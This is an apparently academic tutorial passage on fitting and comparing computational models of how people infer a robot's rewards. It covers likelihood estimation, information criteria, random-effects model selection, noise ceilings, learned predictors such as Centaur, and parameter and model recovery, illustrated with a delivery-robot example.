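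Parameters can also compensate for each other. Chen and colleagues' model contains weights on reward, effort and discomfort, and an exponent that sets how strongly people update on an action. They fixed one further parameter, the reliability of the people in the stories, because they couldn't have estimated it separately from the weights. Even so, the best fit in one experiment had an exponent of 27 with effort and discomfort weights of 0.21 and 0.14, while in another it had an exponent of 0.84 with weights of 3.63 and 4.24. Small weights with a large exponent can produce much the same predictions as large weights with a small exponent, and Chen and colleagues sensibly don't interpret the differences.

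When there are few answers, it helps to add a prior, which states how plausible each parameter value was before the data were seen. Suppose each person answers five questions on which the exact observer is certain, and everybody guesses 20% of the time, so that an answer is wrong with probability 0.1. About 59% of people will make no errors, and their maximum-likelihood guessing rate is 0. Another 33% will make one error and get an estimate of 0.4, and 7% will make two and get 0.8. Nobody's estimate equals the true rate of 0.2. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior that favors low rates, ε(1 − ε)⁷, which peaks at about 0.13, changes the most probable rates for these three groups to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.27.

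### One set of parameters, or one for each person

The five-question example shows the problem with fitting each person separately. *Getting blood from a stone* makes the general point that many sets of parameters are consistent with a few data points, so the same person could get a very different estimate on a second attempt.

Complete pooling avoids this by fitting one set of parameters to everybody's answers, as Chen and colleagues did within each experiment. This suited their design, in which each participant saw each of 16 stories once. But pooling treats people as interchangeable. According to *TreeBUGS*, which describes software for fitting such models, a test on pooled data can reject a model that holds for each individual.

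Hierarchical fitting lies between the two. It gives each person their own guessing rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, which serves as the prior for each person. It estimates the center and spread of that distribution from everyone's answers together. A person's estimate moves toward the group average, a long way if they gave five answers and hardly at all if they gave 500. The modeler still has to choose the shape of the distribution, but *Computational neuroscience across the lifespan* notes that the alternatives make assumptions too. Fitting people separately assumes that nobody's answers carry any information about anybody else.

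It is also unclear who belongs in the group. In *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019) observe that a model's parameters should be estimated from the people who follow that model. If half the participants remember examples and the other half infer rewards, the first half's answers shouldn't influence the estimate of λ for the second. Piray and colleagues therefore estimate the parameters and each person's model together. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* gives some reason to expect such mixtures. It groups people who could learn from experience or by watching others by which of five models fits each person best, and the resulting groups behave differently.

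Averaging people's answers before fitting is worse than pooling them, because the average can show a pattern that no individual shows. Suppose 20 exact observers watch both of the robot's examples, but ten remember only the first and ten only the second. The first ten divide their belief evenly between m = 3 and m = 5, and the other ten between m = 1 and m = 3. The average belief in penalties of 1, 3 and 5 is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The rescaled exponential observer with λ = 1 has nearly the same beliefs after the same two examples: 0.24, 0.51 and 0.24. A researcher who fitted the averages would therefore conclude that people never completely rule out a penalty, although each of the 20 had ruled one out.

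Averaging across people can distort the shape of individual learning. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis of 24 experiments on acquiring skills, with 475 participants. An exponential curve described the progress of more than 80% of individuals better than a power curve did, but averaging shifted the evidence toward the power curve. The problem is starker when people learn by discovering a rule. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that if each person works out the rule suddenly but at a different moment, the group average rises smoothly. Such an average could easily hide someone's sudden realization of what the robot is avoiding.

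### When the model can only be simulated

Sometimes the probability of an answer is too complicated to write down. For example, if people draw routes and the response model includes a planner that makes random mistakes, the probability of a particular route is a sum over everything the planner might have done to produce it. It may still be easy to run the planner and see which routes it draws.

The obvious way to estimate an answer's probability is to run the model a fixed number of times and count the matches. If it never matches, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is −∞, so researchers often add one to both the number of matches and the number of runs. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) shows that every estimate of a log-likelihood from a fixed number of runs is biased, and that the bias can reverse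 the outcome of a model comparison.

The delivery robot example shows this on a small scale, because its true scores are known. With five runs for each of the 20 answers, the exact observer with 10% guessing scores −7.2 on average, and the reward-based observer with λ = 1 scores −7.6. Their true scores are −12.8 and −10.3, so the worse model appears better, and both appear to beat −10.0, the best possible score. The error comes from the four people who said no. The exact observer gives each of their answers a probability of 0.05, but an estimate from five runs can't be lower than 1/6.

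Inverse binomial sampling changes the rule for when to stop. For each answer, the researcher runs the model until it produces the same answer the person gave, and counts the runs, K. The estimated log-probability is 0 if K = 1, and otherwise

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

So a match on the second run gives −1, and a match on the fourth gives −1.83. To see why this is right on average, suppose the model produces the person's answer with probability p. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k runs all miss, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The average estimate is therefore

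−Σₖ (1 − p)^k / k = ln p

where the sum is the standard series for the logarithm. Nothing in the argument requires p to be large.

The method also uses more runs on surprising answers, since an answer with probability p takes 1/p runs on average. For the exact observer with 10% guessing, the 16 yeses take about 17 runs and the four noes take 80, for a total of 97. The reward-based observer needs about 48. Five runs per answer would have taken 100 runs for each model and produced the wrong ranking.

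The estimates are noisy, though. A single pass through the 20 answers typically misses the true score by about 2.6 points for either model, which is as large as the gap between the two models. Averaging 100 passes reduces the error to about 0.26, whereas averaging 100 batches of five runs would still give scores of −7.2 and −7.6. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried the method on three problems from neuroscience and cognitive science, and it generally recovered parameters with less error than fixed sampling with the same average number of runs.

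Simulating a model's answers until one matches a person's answer works only if the model can produce every answer that people gave. The exact observer without guessing, for example, would run forever on the first "no". Answers must also be discrete and reasonably common, so a researcher might sort drawn routes by the number of mud patches they cross instead of waiting for an identical drawing. The search for the best parameters needs an algorithm that tolerates noise. Van Opheusden and colleagues recommend re-estimating the winner's score afterwards, because the best of many noisy scores probably overstates how well the model fits.

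### Rules of thumb and correlations

Huang and colleagues set τ and λ for their driving lessons by reasoning about learners rather than by fitting the observer models to people. The tolerance can't be too large, because people must be teachable, or too small, because people aren't exact. For each model, they tried powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They kept the values for which the observer's belief in the true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last, and from these chose the value that led to the most examples.

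This requires no data, so it suits a robot that has to teach before anyone has answered a question. But without people's answers to set the parameter, an observer model could do badly in the experiment because its parameter was wrong rather than because its account of people was wrong. Changing λ by a factor of ten can matter a lot. For the 20 answers about the detour, the reward-based observer scores −10.5 with λ = 0.1, −10.3 with λ = 1 and −42.8 with λ = 10.

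Another approach is to report the correlation between a model's predictions and people's average answers. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) also uses correlation to fit its model. It asks 50 people how likely a ball is to hit certain objects, and picks the simulator noise that maximizes the correlation between the model's predictions and theirs.

A correlation ignores the level and the spread of the predictions. Suppose 20 people answer each of three questions about the robot, and 20%, 50% and 80% of them say yes. A model that predicts 55%, 60% and 65% has a correlation of 1 with these shares. Its log-likelihood over the 60 answers is −40.5, barely better than the −41.6 of a coin flip and far from the −33.9 of a model that predicts the right shares. The difference between 55% and 20% is important when a robot has to judge whether a person has understood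 it.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, deal with part of this problem. They studied when players of a treasure-hunting game stop to watch others, kept their model's parameters fixed across four experiments, and reported Lin's concordance coefficient alongside the correlation. For predictions x and averages y, the coefficient is

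2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

which falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. In the example with three questions it is 0.28. Ying and colleagues' model scored 0.89. Fixing the parameters also means that the model couldn't adjust to each new experiment, which makes the agreement more impressive. Concordance still works on averages, though, so it can't distinguish 20 people who are each 50% sure from ten who are certain of one answer and ten who are certain of the other.

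Likelihoods can give little idea of how differently two models behave, because individual answers are noisy. Chen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.99 between their model and people's average ratings, but differences between the stories and conditions accounted for only 24% to 50% of the variation in single ratings. In their first experiment, with 481 people, the full model beat a version that ignores relationships by 0.08 points of log-likelihood per person, or nearly 40 points over the whole group, on stories left out of the fitting. Yet the version without relationships predicted almost the same inferences for coworkers as for couples, while people's inferences clearly differed. Chen and colleagues had planned to use likelihood as their main measure and correlation as a secondary one, but swapped them, partly because of this problem. Under their original plan, the full model's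 advantage in likelihood over this version was indistinguishable from zero in two of the six experiments, which readers would not have guessed from the correlations alone.

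## Comparing models by likelihood and by prediction of unseen answers

In the delivery example, a model with no theory of how people infer reward can have a higher likelihood than both fitted observers. It gives each of the 20 people their own probability of predicting a second detour, which is 1 for the 16 who said yes and 0 for the four who said no. Its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible, compared with −10.0 for both the exact observer with 40% guessing and the reward-based observer with λ = 0.54. But its 20 probabilities can't be used to predict what a 21st person would say.

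A single extra parameter has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a researcher adds a guessing rate to the reward-based observer, the best log-likelihood can't fall, because the rate can be set to zero. Part of any rise comes from fitting chance features of the sample. Comparing best fits therefore favors the more flexible model, whether or not it describes people better.

### Correcting for flexibility

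The simplest correction charges a model for each parameter. Let L̂ be the highest likelihood the model can reach, k the number of fitted parameters and n the number of answers. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L̂

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L̂

and lower values are better. Each tied observer has one parameter and a log-likelihood of −10.0, so its AIC is 2 + 20.0 = 22.0. A model in which everybody flips a coin has no parameters and a log-likelihood of −13.9, so its AIC is 27.7. With 20 answers, ln n is about 3.0, and the BICs are 23.0 and 27.7. The model with 20 separate probabilities now comes last, with an AIC of 40.0 and a BIC of 59.9.

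The two formulas look alike but estimate different things. AIC estimates how badly the fitted model would predict a fresh sample from the same experiment. BIC approximates a quantity from Bayesian statistics, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the answers y under model M after averaging over the model's parameters θ_M:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ_M, M) · p(θ_M | M) dθ_M

The second factor is the prior on the parameters. A flexible model spreads its predictions over many possible data sets, so it gives less probability to the one that occurred. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Rosa, Bestmann and colleagues (2010) note in *Bayesian model selection maps for group studies* that a Bayes factor above 20 conventionally counts as strong evidence and makes the favored model more than 95% probable if the two models were equally probable beforehand.

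If every guessing rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible in advance, the Bayes factor for the exact observer against coin flipping is 20.5. If the researcher had been sure that people guess at most 20% of the time, it would be 5.4, because this prior excludes the rates that fit best. BIC ignores the prior. *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts* uses the usual conversion, p(y | M) ≈ exp(−BIC/2), which gives a Bayes factor of 10.6 for the exact observer.

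The marginal likelihood can also differ between models that have the same AIC and BIC. The exact observer with guessing can predict anywhere from 50% to 100% yeses, depending on the guessing rate. The reward-based observer predicts at least 67% for any λ, because the detour always counts somewhat against m = 1. Its range is slightly narrower, and the observed answers fell within it. With an exponential prior on λ that has a mean of 1, the Bayes factor is about 1.4 in favor of the reward-based observer. That is far too little to choose between them, but it shows that two models with one parameter each can differ in flexibility.

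Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The researcher divides the answers into parts, fits the model to all parts but one, scores the part left out, and repeats this for every part f:

CV = Σ_f ln p(y_f | θ̂ fitted without y_f)

Leaving out one answer at a time, the fitted share of yeses is 15/19 when the missing answer is a yes and 16/19 when it is a no. The total log-likelihood of the left-out answers is 16·ln(15/19) + 4·ln(3/19), or −11.2. As expected, this is worse than the −10.0 from fitting all the answers, but it is still better than the coin flip's −13.9. Half the AIC with its sign reversed is −11.0. The two results are close because leave-one-out and AIC become equivalent as samples grow, as Busemeyer and Wang (2000) point out in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*.

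AIC and BIC can disagree when an extra parameter improves the fit only modestly. AIC favors adding the parameter if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. BIC requires a rise of more than half of ln n, which is about 1.5 for 20 answers and 3.5 for 1,000. If a guessing rate raises the log-likelihood by 2.5 over 1,000 answers, AIC therefore favors keeping it and BIC favors dropping it. If those answers come from 20 people giving 50 each, the right value of n is debatable, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With n = 20, BIC would also favor keeping the guessing rate.

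None of these criteria is best in general. The MBB team's *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, a manual page for a software toolbox, says that no score can be called better until the scores have been tested on answers simulated from the models being compared. For observer models, the aim of the comparison also gives some guidance. A researcher who wants to predict the answers of the next group of people in the same experiment has a reason to use AIC or cross-validation. One who wants to know which account of people the data support has a reason to use the marginal likelihood, if the priors are defensible.

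### When people in a group differ

All of these scores can be computed for each person separately, which raises the question of how to combine them. The obvious method is to add up the log marginal likelihoods, as if one model had produced everybody's answers. A large total can then come from very few people. In this invented example, ten people have answered enough questions about the delivery robot to give each of them a score under two models:

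| Person | Approximate observer | Exemplar observer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8, each | −12.0 | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| 9 | −9.0 | −17.0 | +8.0 |
| 10 | −8.0 | −16.0 | +8.0 |
| Total | −113.0 | −117.0 | +4.0 |

The total favors the approximate observer by 4 points, a Bayes factor of 55, although the exemplar observer better describes eight out of ten people. Rosa and colleagues found this problem in real data when they compared two models of brain activity in 12 people. At some brain locations, nearly everyone's data favored one model, but a single person's extreme score made the sum favor the other.

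*Bayesian model selection for group studies* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2009) proposed treating the model as something that varies from person to person. Its method, random-effects selection, estimates how common each model is in the population. It starts by assuming that the models are equally common, then computes the probability that each model produced each person's answers, given that person's scores and the current estimate. Adding these probabilities over people gives an expected number of users for each model, which is used to update the estimate. These steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the final estimate is about 70% for the exemplar observer and 30% for the approximate one. Persons 9 and 10 still count as firm users of the approximate observer, but each adds at most one to its expected number of users.

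The sum identifies the single model that best accounts for all ten people together, and it correctly reflects how badly the exemplar observer does on two of them. But it doesn't show how most people reason. Random-effects selection is better suited to that question. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, a study of people learning whether to trust an adviser, used it because the task was meant to bring out individual differences. People who watch a robot seem at least as likely to differ.

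Random-effects results usually come with an exceedance probability, the probability that a model is more common than every other candidate. For the exemplar observer in the table it is 0.92, which sounds decisive for ten people. But it takes for granted that the models differ in how common they are. The protected exceedance probability allows for the possibility that they don't:

PEP = (1 − BOR) · EP + BOR / K

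Here EP is the exceedance probability, K is the number of models, and BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the probability that all the models are equally common. In the example, BOR is a little over one half and the protected exceedance probability is about 0.7. With 40 people in the same proportions, the protected exceedance probability would be about 0.9, but the summed score would favor the other model by 16 points, a Bayes factor of nearly nine million. More data would therefore make the two methods disagree more strongly.

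The correction can be large in published work. *Aberrant computational mechanisms of social learning and decision-making*, a study of people with schizophrenia or borderline personality disorder, compared eight models and reported that one outperformed the rest. That model's exceedance probability was 0.914, but its protected exceedance probability was 0.173, barely above the 0.125 expected by chance with eight models. The reported figures imply a 94% probability that the eight models were equally common.

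Researchers disagree about how many people a model comparison needs. *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* recounts Piray's 2025 argument that many studies have too few people and that summing scores can produce very high false-positive rates. *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies* agrees about summing, but objects that any calculation of the number of people needed depends on how strongly one assumes the data favor the right model. For observer models, that strength depends largely on the questions people are asked.

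### What to hold out

How informative cross-validation is depends on what the researcher leaves out. In a study where people learn a robot's reward, there are five options. The last column of the table shows whether a researcher could pass the test without an observer model, using only a record of the share of people who gave each answer to each question after each lesson.

| Held out | Example | Could a record of past answers pass? |
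|---|---|---|
| Answers | One of the five predictions that each person made | Yes |
| People | New people who get the same lesson and question | Yes |
| Environments | The same lesson, then a question about a new patch of mud | No |
| Example sets | A new lesson, then the old question | No |
| Reward functions | A robot that hardly minds mud but avoids turns | No |

A robot that chooses examples to teach people needs the kinds of predictions in the last three rows. Huang and colleagues' search, for instance, scores many candidate environments by what a learner would conclude from each, and participants have seen almost none of them. The robot's own weights may also differ from any that the researchers tested. A record of past answers can't predict what people would conclude in these new cases, though it would predict new people's answers in the old conditions nearly as well as any model.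 Comparing models on held-out answers or people therefore doesn't test the predictions needed to choose examples.

The one exception is a system that adapts to its user, like the one Qian and colleagues built. It has to predict a person's later answers from earlier ones, so holding out answers is the right test of that ability. Holding out people is still useful as a minimum test, because a robot will always meet new people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which develops tests for models of brain activity, separates generalization to new measurements, new subjects and new conditions, and allows for new subjects and conditions at the same time. That last case is closest to a robot giving a newly chosen lesson to someone it has not met.

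Busemeyer and Wang turned the idea into a procedure called the generalization criterion. The researcher divides an experiment's conditions into a calibration design and a generalization design, and fits each model to the first. After checking that the fitted parameters are precise enough and that the models make different predictions for the second design, the researcher scores those predictions without refitting the models. Cross-validation instead tests the models on new data from the same design. With a large sample this adds almost nothing, because the two halves of the data converge on the same averages and an overly flexible model fits both best.

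The demonstration used simulated choices between risky options, generated by a model whose predictions depend on how variable the payoffs are. The candidate models were calibrated on 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs and tested on 12 with large payoffs. One candidate had six free parameters but ignored variability. Another had only two and included variability, but was wrong in other details. On the calibration data, AIC favored the six-parameter model (44.8 against 176.8, measured relative to the model that generated the choices). On the large payoffs, its misfit was 74,216, against 272 for the two-parameter model and 6,420 for a crude one-parameter model. Each condition had 2,000 simulated choices, so a shortage of data does not explain the six-parameter model's poor predictions.

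The same procedure can be used to compare the tied observers of the delivery robot. A researcher could calibrate both on the 20 answers, then show new people the same detour three times before asking the same question. Repetition doesn't change the exact observer's inference, so with 40% guessing it still predicts that 80% of people will say yes. The reward-based observer with λ = 0.54 assigns a higher probability to a high mud penalty after each repetition, and now predicts 94%. If 19 of 20 new people say yes, their answers are about six times as probable under the reward-based observer. If 16 say yes, the answers are about 11 times as probable under the exact observer. Either result would break the tie, which cross-validation on the first question cannot do. However, a guessing rate fitted to only 20 answers is too uncertain to pass the check on precision, so the calibration stage needs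 more people.

The method also assumes that parameters stay fixed from one design to the next, which may not hold. For example, someone might guess more often when the roads get complicated. Busemeyer and Wang let a researcher refit some parameters in the second design if every model gets the same number of new ones. They also describe fitting models to people's choices and then predicting how long the choices took. A study of observers might similarly fit models to drawn routes and predict slider reports. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* shows that the approach can work with reported beliefs. In that experiment, 11 people watched moving dots for about 1,000 trials each and rated probabilities at different pairs of moments. The study then compared how well the models predicted ratings in new conditions.

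### When the best model is still a poor one

Every score so far is relative. An AIC of 22.0 means nothing by itself, and the model with the lowest AIC may still be a bad one. *A Workflow for Building Computationally Rational Models of Human Behavior* therefore checks each model by itself before ranking them, and treats selection as relevant only after at least one candidate has passed.

A common way to do this is a posterior predictive check. The researcher draws parameter values from their posterior distribution (the range of values that remain plausible after fitting), simulates new sets of answers with them, and compares these with the real answers on some feature that matters. Suppose each of the 20 people answers the detour question five times without feedback, and 16 say yes every time while four say no every time. A fitted observer that treats everyone alike predicts 80% yeses and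 easily beats coin flipping, with a log-likelihood of −50.0 against −69.3. But in simulations from that model, only about a third of people say yes all five times, compared with 16 of the 20 real people, and only about one in 3,000 says no all five times, compared with four of the 20. Occasional guessing therefore doesn't explain the four people who always said no, and both tied observers fail for the same reason.

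A noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach, given how much people's answers vary. For the original 20 answers, predicting each one from the average of all 20 gives a score of −10.0, which is slightly too high because each answer helps to predict itself. Predicting each from the average of the other 19 gives −11.2, which is slightly too low because the average includes fewer people. The true ceiling usually lies between the two. A model's score can then be read as a share of the distance between chance and the ceiling. The model from the previous section whose predictions correlated perfectly with people's answers covers only 14% of that distance when the higher ceiling is used.

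The ceiling also depends on what information a model may use. In the example with five repetitions, the best score for a model that uses only the question is −50.0. A model that also uses each person's first answer, and predicts that they will repeat it, scores −10.0 on the first answers and 0 on the later ones, for a total of −10.0. A ceiling based on group averages therefore applies only to models of the average person, and models that track individuals can exceed it.

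### Learned predictors as a benchmark

In most experiments on learning, people's answers depend on what happened earlier in the session, and no two people have quite the same session. There are therefore no repeated answers to estimate a ceiling from, meaning a limit on how well any model could predict the answers. One substitute is a flexible model trained to predict answers with as little theory as possible. If it predicts much better than the observer models, they are missing some regularity. If it doesn't, they may still be missing one, because the flexible model may have had too little data to learn it. Its performance is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling.

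The best-known attempt to build one predictor for many experiments is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, into text. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. On participants held out of training, Centaur's average log-likelihood per answer was −0.44, against −0.56 for established models of each task. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Centaur predicted answers better than the established model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

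Some of this gap may be unrelated to theory, because Binz and colleagues fitted each established model with one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their record. They could estimate a noise ceiling for only two data sets, one of choices between gambles and one of choices between sooner and later rewards. Centaur scored well above both ceilings. When they gave it each question without the person's other answers, it only matched the established models, at roughly half the ceiling, so its advantage on these two tasks came from the rest of the person's record.

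Binz and colleagues also held out variations of tasks, as well as people. In one test, they gave Centaur a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, they gave it a choice among three slot machines when the closest training experiment had two. Centaur did better than the established models on both. In the second test, the established model, with parameters from the two-machine task, had an average log-likelihood of −0.98, not far above the −1.10 of random guessing among three options. Binz and colleagues had no fix for this failure, which fitting and testing on the same task would not have revealed.

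For building observer models, the most useful part of the paper is scientific regret minimization, a procedure that shows where a theory falls short as well as by how much. Binz and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model had proposed that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties by the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this rule had an AIC of 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur. They looked at the answers that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favored it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two strategies, and the AIC fell to 71.7. Researchers could do the same with observer models. If a learned predictor matched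 some of people's route predictions that the approximate observer missed, they could check whether, say, people expected the robot to repeat its last route.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what Centaur bases its predictions on. They took the four tasks it predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted better than the established models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of choices, it predicted better on two. Its performance dropped significantly each time, so it was using the text to some extent, but Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers.

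This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a more limited objection to using it as a benchmark, because people really do repeat and alternate, so a predictor that captures these patterns is accurate about their answers. However, if part of the gap reflects a habit of pressing the same key twice, the gap overstates how much is left to explain about people's beliefs. A study of observer models could separate habits from beliefs by also training a predictor on the sequence of answers alone. Only the improvement from adding the robot's examples would reflect what people learned from them.

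Two other replies bear on how widely such a benchmark applies. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. If so, its estimate of what is predictable is safest for conditions where it has been compared with people, which is a drawback when the interesting conditions are new lessons. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments, so it is unclear whether people and the model face the same task. For driving or delivery routes, a text version would differ greatly from a picture. Binz and colleagues themselves note that their format excludes experiments that can't be put into language.

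Even when a learned predictor does much better than existing theories, a readable theory that closes the gap may still be found. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes candidate models of people as short computer programs, without any fine-tuning on people's answers. These programs have interpretable parameters, like λ or a guessing rate, and they matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models handwritten by researchers.

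## Checking that the true model and its parameters can be recovered

The 20 answers about the delivery robot's detour can't distinguish an exact observer who guesses 40% of the time from a reward-based observer with λ = 0.54, because both would say yes 80% of the time. A researcher could have discovered this before recruiting anyone by simulating answers from observers whose model and parameters are known, running the planned analysis on those answers, and checking whether it recovers them. Researchers call this parameter recovery when they check estimates of values such as λ or a guessing rate, and model recovery when they check whether the analysis identifies the observer model that produced the answers.

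### Getting the numbers back

To check parameter recovery, a researcher picks a true value, simulates answers to the planned questions, fits the model to them, and compares the fitted value with the true one. Repeating this over many values shows where the fit can be trusted. Wilson and Collins advise plotting fitted against true values as well as reporting the correlation, because a plot shows whether the fit is biased or fails only in part of the range. They also advise checking whether the fitted parameters correlate with each other when the true ones didn't, which would mean a change in one parameter can offset a change in another.

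Suppose 20 simulated people reason like the reward-based observer with λ = 0.54, and each predicts whether the robot will go around a patch of mud when that takes two extra actions. In about 9% of studies, 13 or fewer people say yes and the best-fitting λ is 0, which would mean that people learned nothing from the robot's example. In another 41% of studies, at least 17 say yes and the estimate is about 0.9 or higher, or infinite if everyone says yes. With 200 people, 95% of the estimates fall between about 0.3 and 0.9. The guessing rate is also hard to estimate from 20 answers. When the true rate is 40%, the estimate falls between 30% and 50% in only 60% of studies.

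Testing more people doesn't help if a parameter isn't identifiable, meaning that other parameters can cancel out the effect of changing it. If the reward-based observer may also guess, a λ of 0.54 without guessing, a λ of 1 with 17% guessing, and an infinite λ (the exact observer) with 40% guessing all predict 80% yeses. Testing a thousand people would give a more precise estimate of the 80% but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

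*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes whether a parameter is identifiable, which is a property of the likelihood, from how precisely it can be estimated at realistic sample sizes. In its simulations of people choosing between gambles, one parameter was identifiable in principle but needed more data to estimate precisely. Doubling the number of choices with unknown odds cut the error in its estimate by 27%, while adding the same number of choices of a different kind did not clearly reduce the error.

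Leaving out a nuisance parameter can also distort the estimate of the parameter of interest. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who slightly favored the left-hand option. A model without this bias recovered the learning rate and the randomness of choices much less accurately than a model with it. Similarly, if people judging the delivery robot have λ = 1 and guess 17% of the time, fitting a model that ignores guessing gives λ = 0.54, which makes them seem worse at reasoning than they are.

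Careless answers can also make it hard to tell how people reason. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulated a model with one parameter for noise in perception and another for noise in action. Its parameters could be recovered when action noise was low but not when it was high.

### Getting the model back

For model recovery, the researcher simulates many data sets from each candidate model, fits every candidate to every data set, and picks a winner for each with the same scoring rule that will be used on the real data. A confusion matrix records how often each candidate wins, with one row for each true model and one column for each fitted model. If recovery is perfect, each row has 100% in the column for its true model.

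For the two delivery observers and the single question about the two-action detour, the rows are identical because the comparison comes out the same whichever observer produced the answers. When 14 or more of the 20 people say yes, which happens in about 91% of simulated studies, both models can match the share exactly, so they tie. When fewer say yes, the exact observer with guessing wins, because the reward-based observer can't predict less than 67%. If a coin flip decides ties, the exact observer wins 54% of the time in both rows, so the comparison gives no evidence about how people reason.

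Wilson and Collins illustrate a subtler problem using five models of someone choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. They simulated each model 100 times and compared the models by BIC. When the simplest model, random button-pressing, had produced the data, BIC always selected it. When the data came from the most complex model, which combines learning from rewards with a habit of repeating choices, BIC selected that model only 30% of the time. Yet a result favoring the complex model is more trustworthy. If all five models were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the complex model produced the data is 97% when BIC selects it, because BIC rarely selects it for data from the other models. The corresponding probability for random pressing is only 54%, because noisy data from the other models often look random too.

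Wilson and Collins call the matrix of these second probabilities the inversion matrix. It follows from the confusion matrix by Bayes' rule, and it is the one a researcher needs after fitting real data and finding a winning model.

The matrix also depends on the parameter values used in the simulations. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, their five models became much easier to tell apart. A reward-based observer with λ = 3 predicts 98% yes answers to the two-action detour, so it would be hard to distinguish from an exact observer who rarely guesses. A recovery study should therefore use values close to those that fit real people, or it may show only that the models can be told apart at unrealistic values.

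A more general model can be especially hard to recover. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), the fullest model was often mistaken for one of two simpler models, probably because it contains all of their learning rules. AIC recovered the models slightly better than BIC. The observer models are similarly nested once both are allowed to guess, because the reward-based observer approaches the exact one as λ grows.

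### A detour that costs nothing

A second question can resolve the tie between inexact inference and careless answering. Suppose the way around the mud takes no extra actions. The robot would then go around whether it loses 1, 3 or 5 points for crossing mud, so people can answer correctly without having learned anything. The reward-based observer without guessing predicts that everyone will say yes. The exact observer with 40% guessing predicts that 80% will, because people who guess do so on easy questions too.

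The question about the free detour also solves the identifiability problem. The three explanations, with λ = 0.54, λ = 1 and an infinite λ, predict that 100%, 91% and 80% of the answers to it will be yes. These answers determine the guessing rate, and the answers to the two-action question then determine λ.

The table shows the confusion matrix before and after the researcher adds the free detour, with 20 people answering each question.

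| People simulated | Questions | Exact wins | Reward-based wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 40% guessing | Two-action detour | 54% | 46% |
| Reward-based, λ = 0.54 | Two-action detour | 54% | 46% |
| Exact, 40% guessing | Two-action and free detours | 99% | 1% |
| Reward-based, λ = 0.54 | Two-action and free detours | 1% | 99% |

The last two rows are too optimistic about real people because they assume that a reward-based observer never makes a mistake, so a single "no" to the free detour rules that model out. Suppose instead that both models include a guessing rate and that people who reason like the reward-based observer guess 5% of the time. BIC then picks the correct model for 97% of the studies that exact observers produced, but only 59% of those that reward-based observers produced. AIC, which penalizes the extra parameter less, does so for 91% and 79%. BIC is right about 94% of the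 time when it picks the reward-based observer, but only about 70% of the time when it picks the exact one. A researcher who knew this in advance would recruit more than 20 people or treat a result favoring the exact observer as weak evidence.

The figure of 100% also assumes that people expect the robot to take its best route from now on. If they expect it to keep making mistakes, the value of λ that fits the original 20 answers is about 1.16, and the predicted share for the free detour is 96%, still far from 80%. A person might also say no because they think the robot likes mud, which none of the candidate rewards allows, so it would be sensible to ask those who say no why.

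### Good lessons can be poor data

Some questions barely distinguish the observers. Suppose people have seen the first detour and must now predict what the robot will do when avoiding a patch takes four extra actions. The robot will go around only if the penalty is 5. The exact observer gives going around a probability of 0.50, whether or not it includes guessing, and the reward-based observer with λ = 1 gives it 0.49. It would take around 10,000 answers to get 20-to-1 evidence for one observer over the other. With the fitted λ of 0.54, the reward-based observer predicts 0.46, and about 740 answers would be enough. The question about the free detour needs about 14 answers, if nobody answers by mistake.

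The examples matter as much as the questions for telling the models apart. Suppose the robot shows its two informative examples, the two-action detour and the drive through mud that would take four extra actions to avoid, five times each. Both observers correctly infer that the penalty is most likely 3, but they make nearly the same predictions about people's answers. The exact observer with 40% guessing predicts that 80% of people will expect a detour at a two-action patch and 20% at a four-action patch, while the reward-based observer predicts 82% and 18%.

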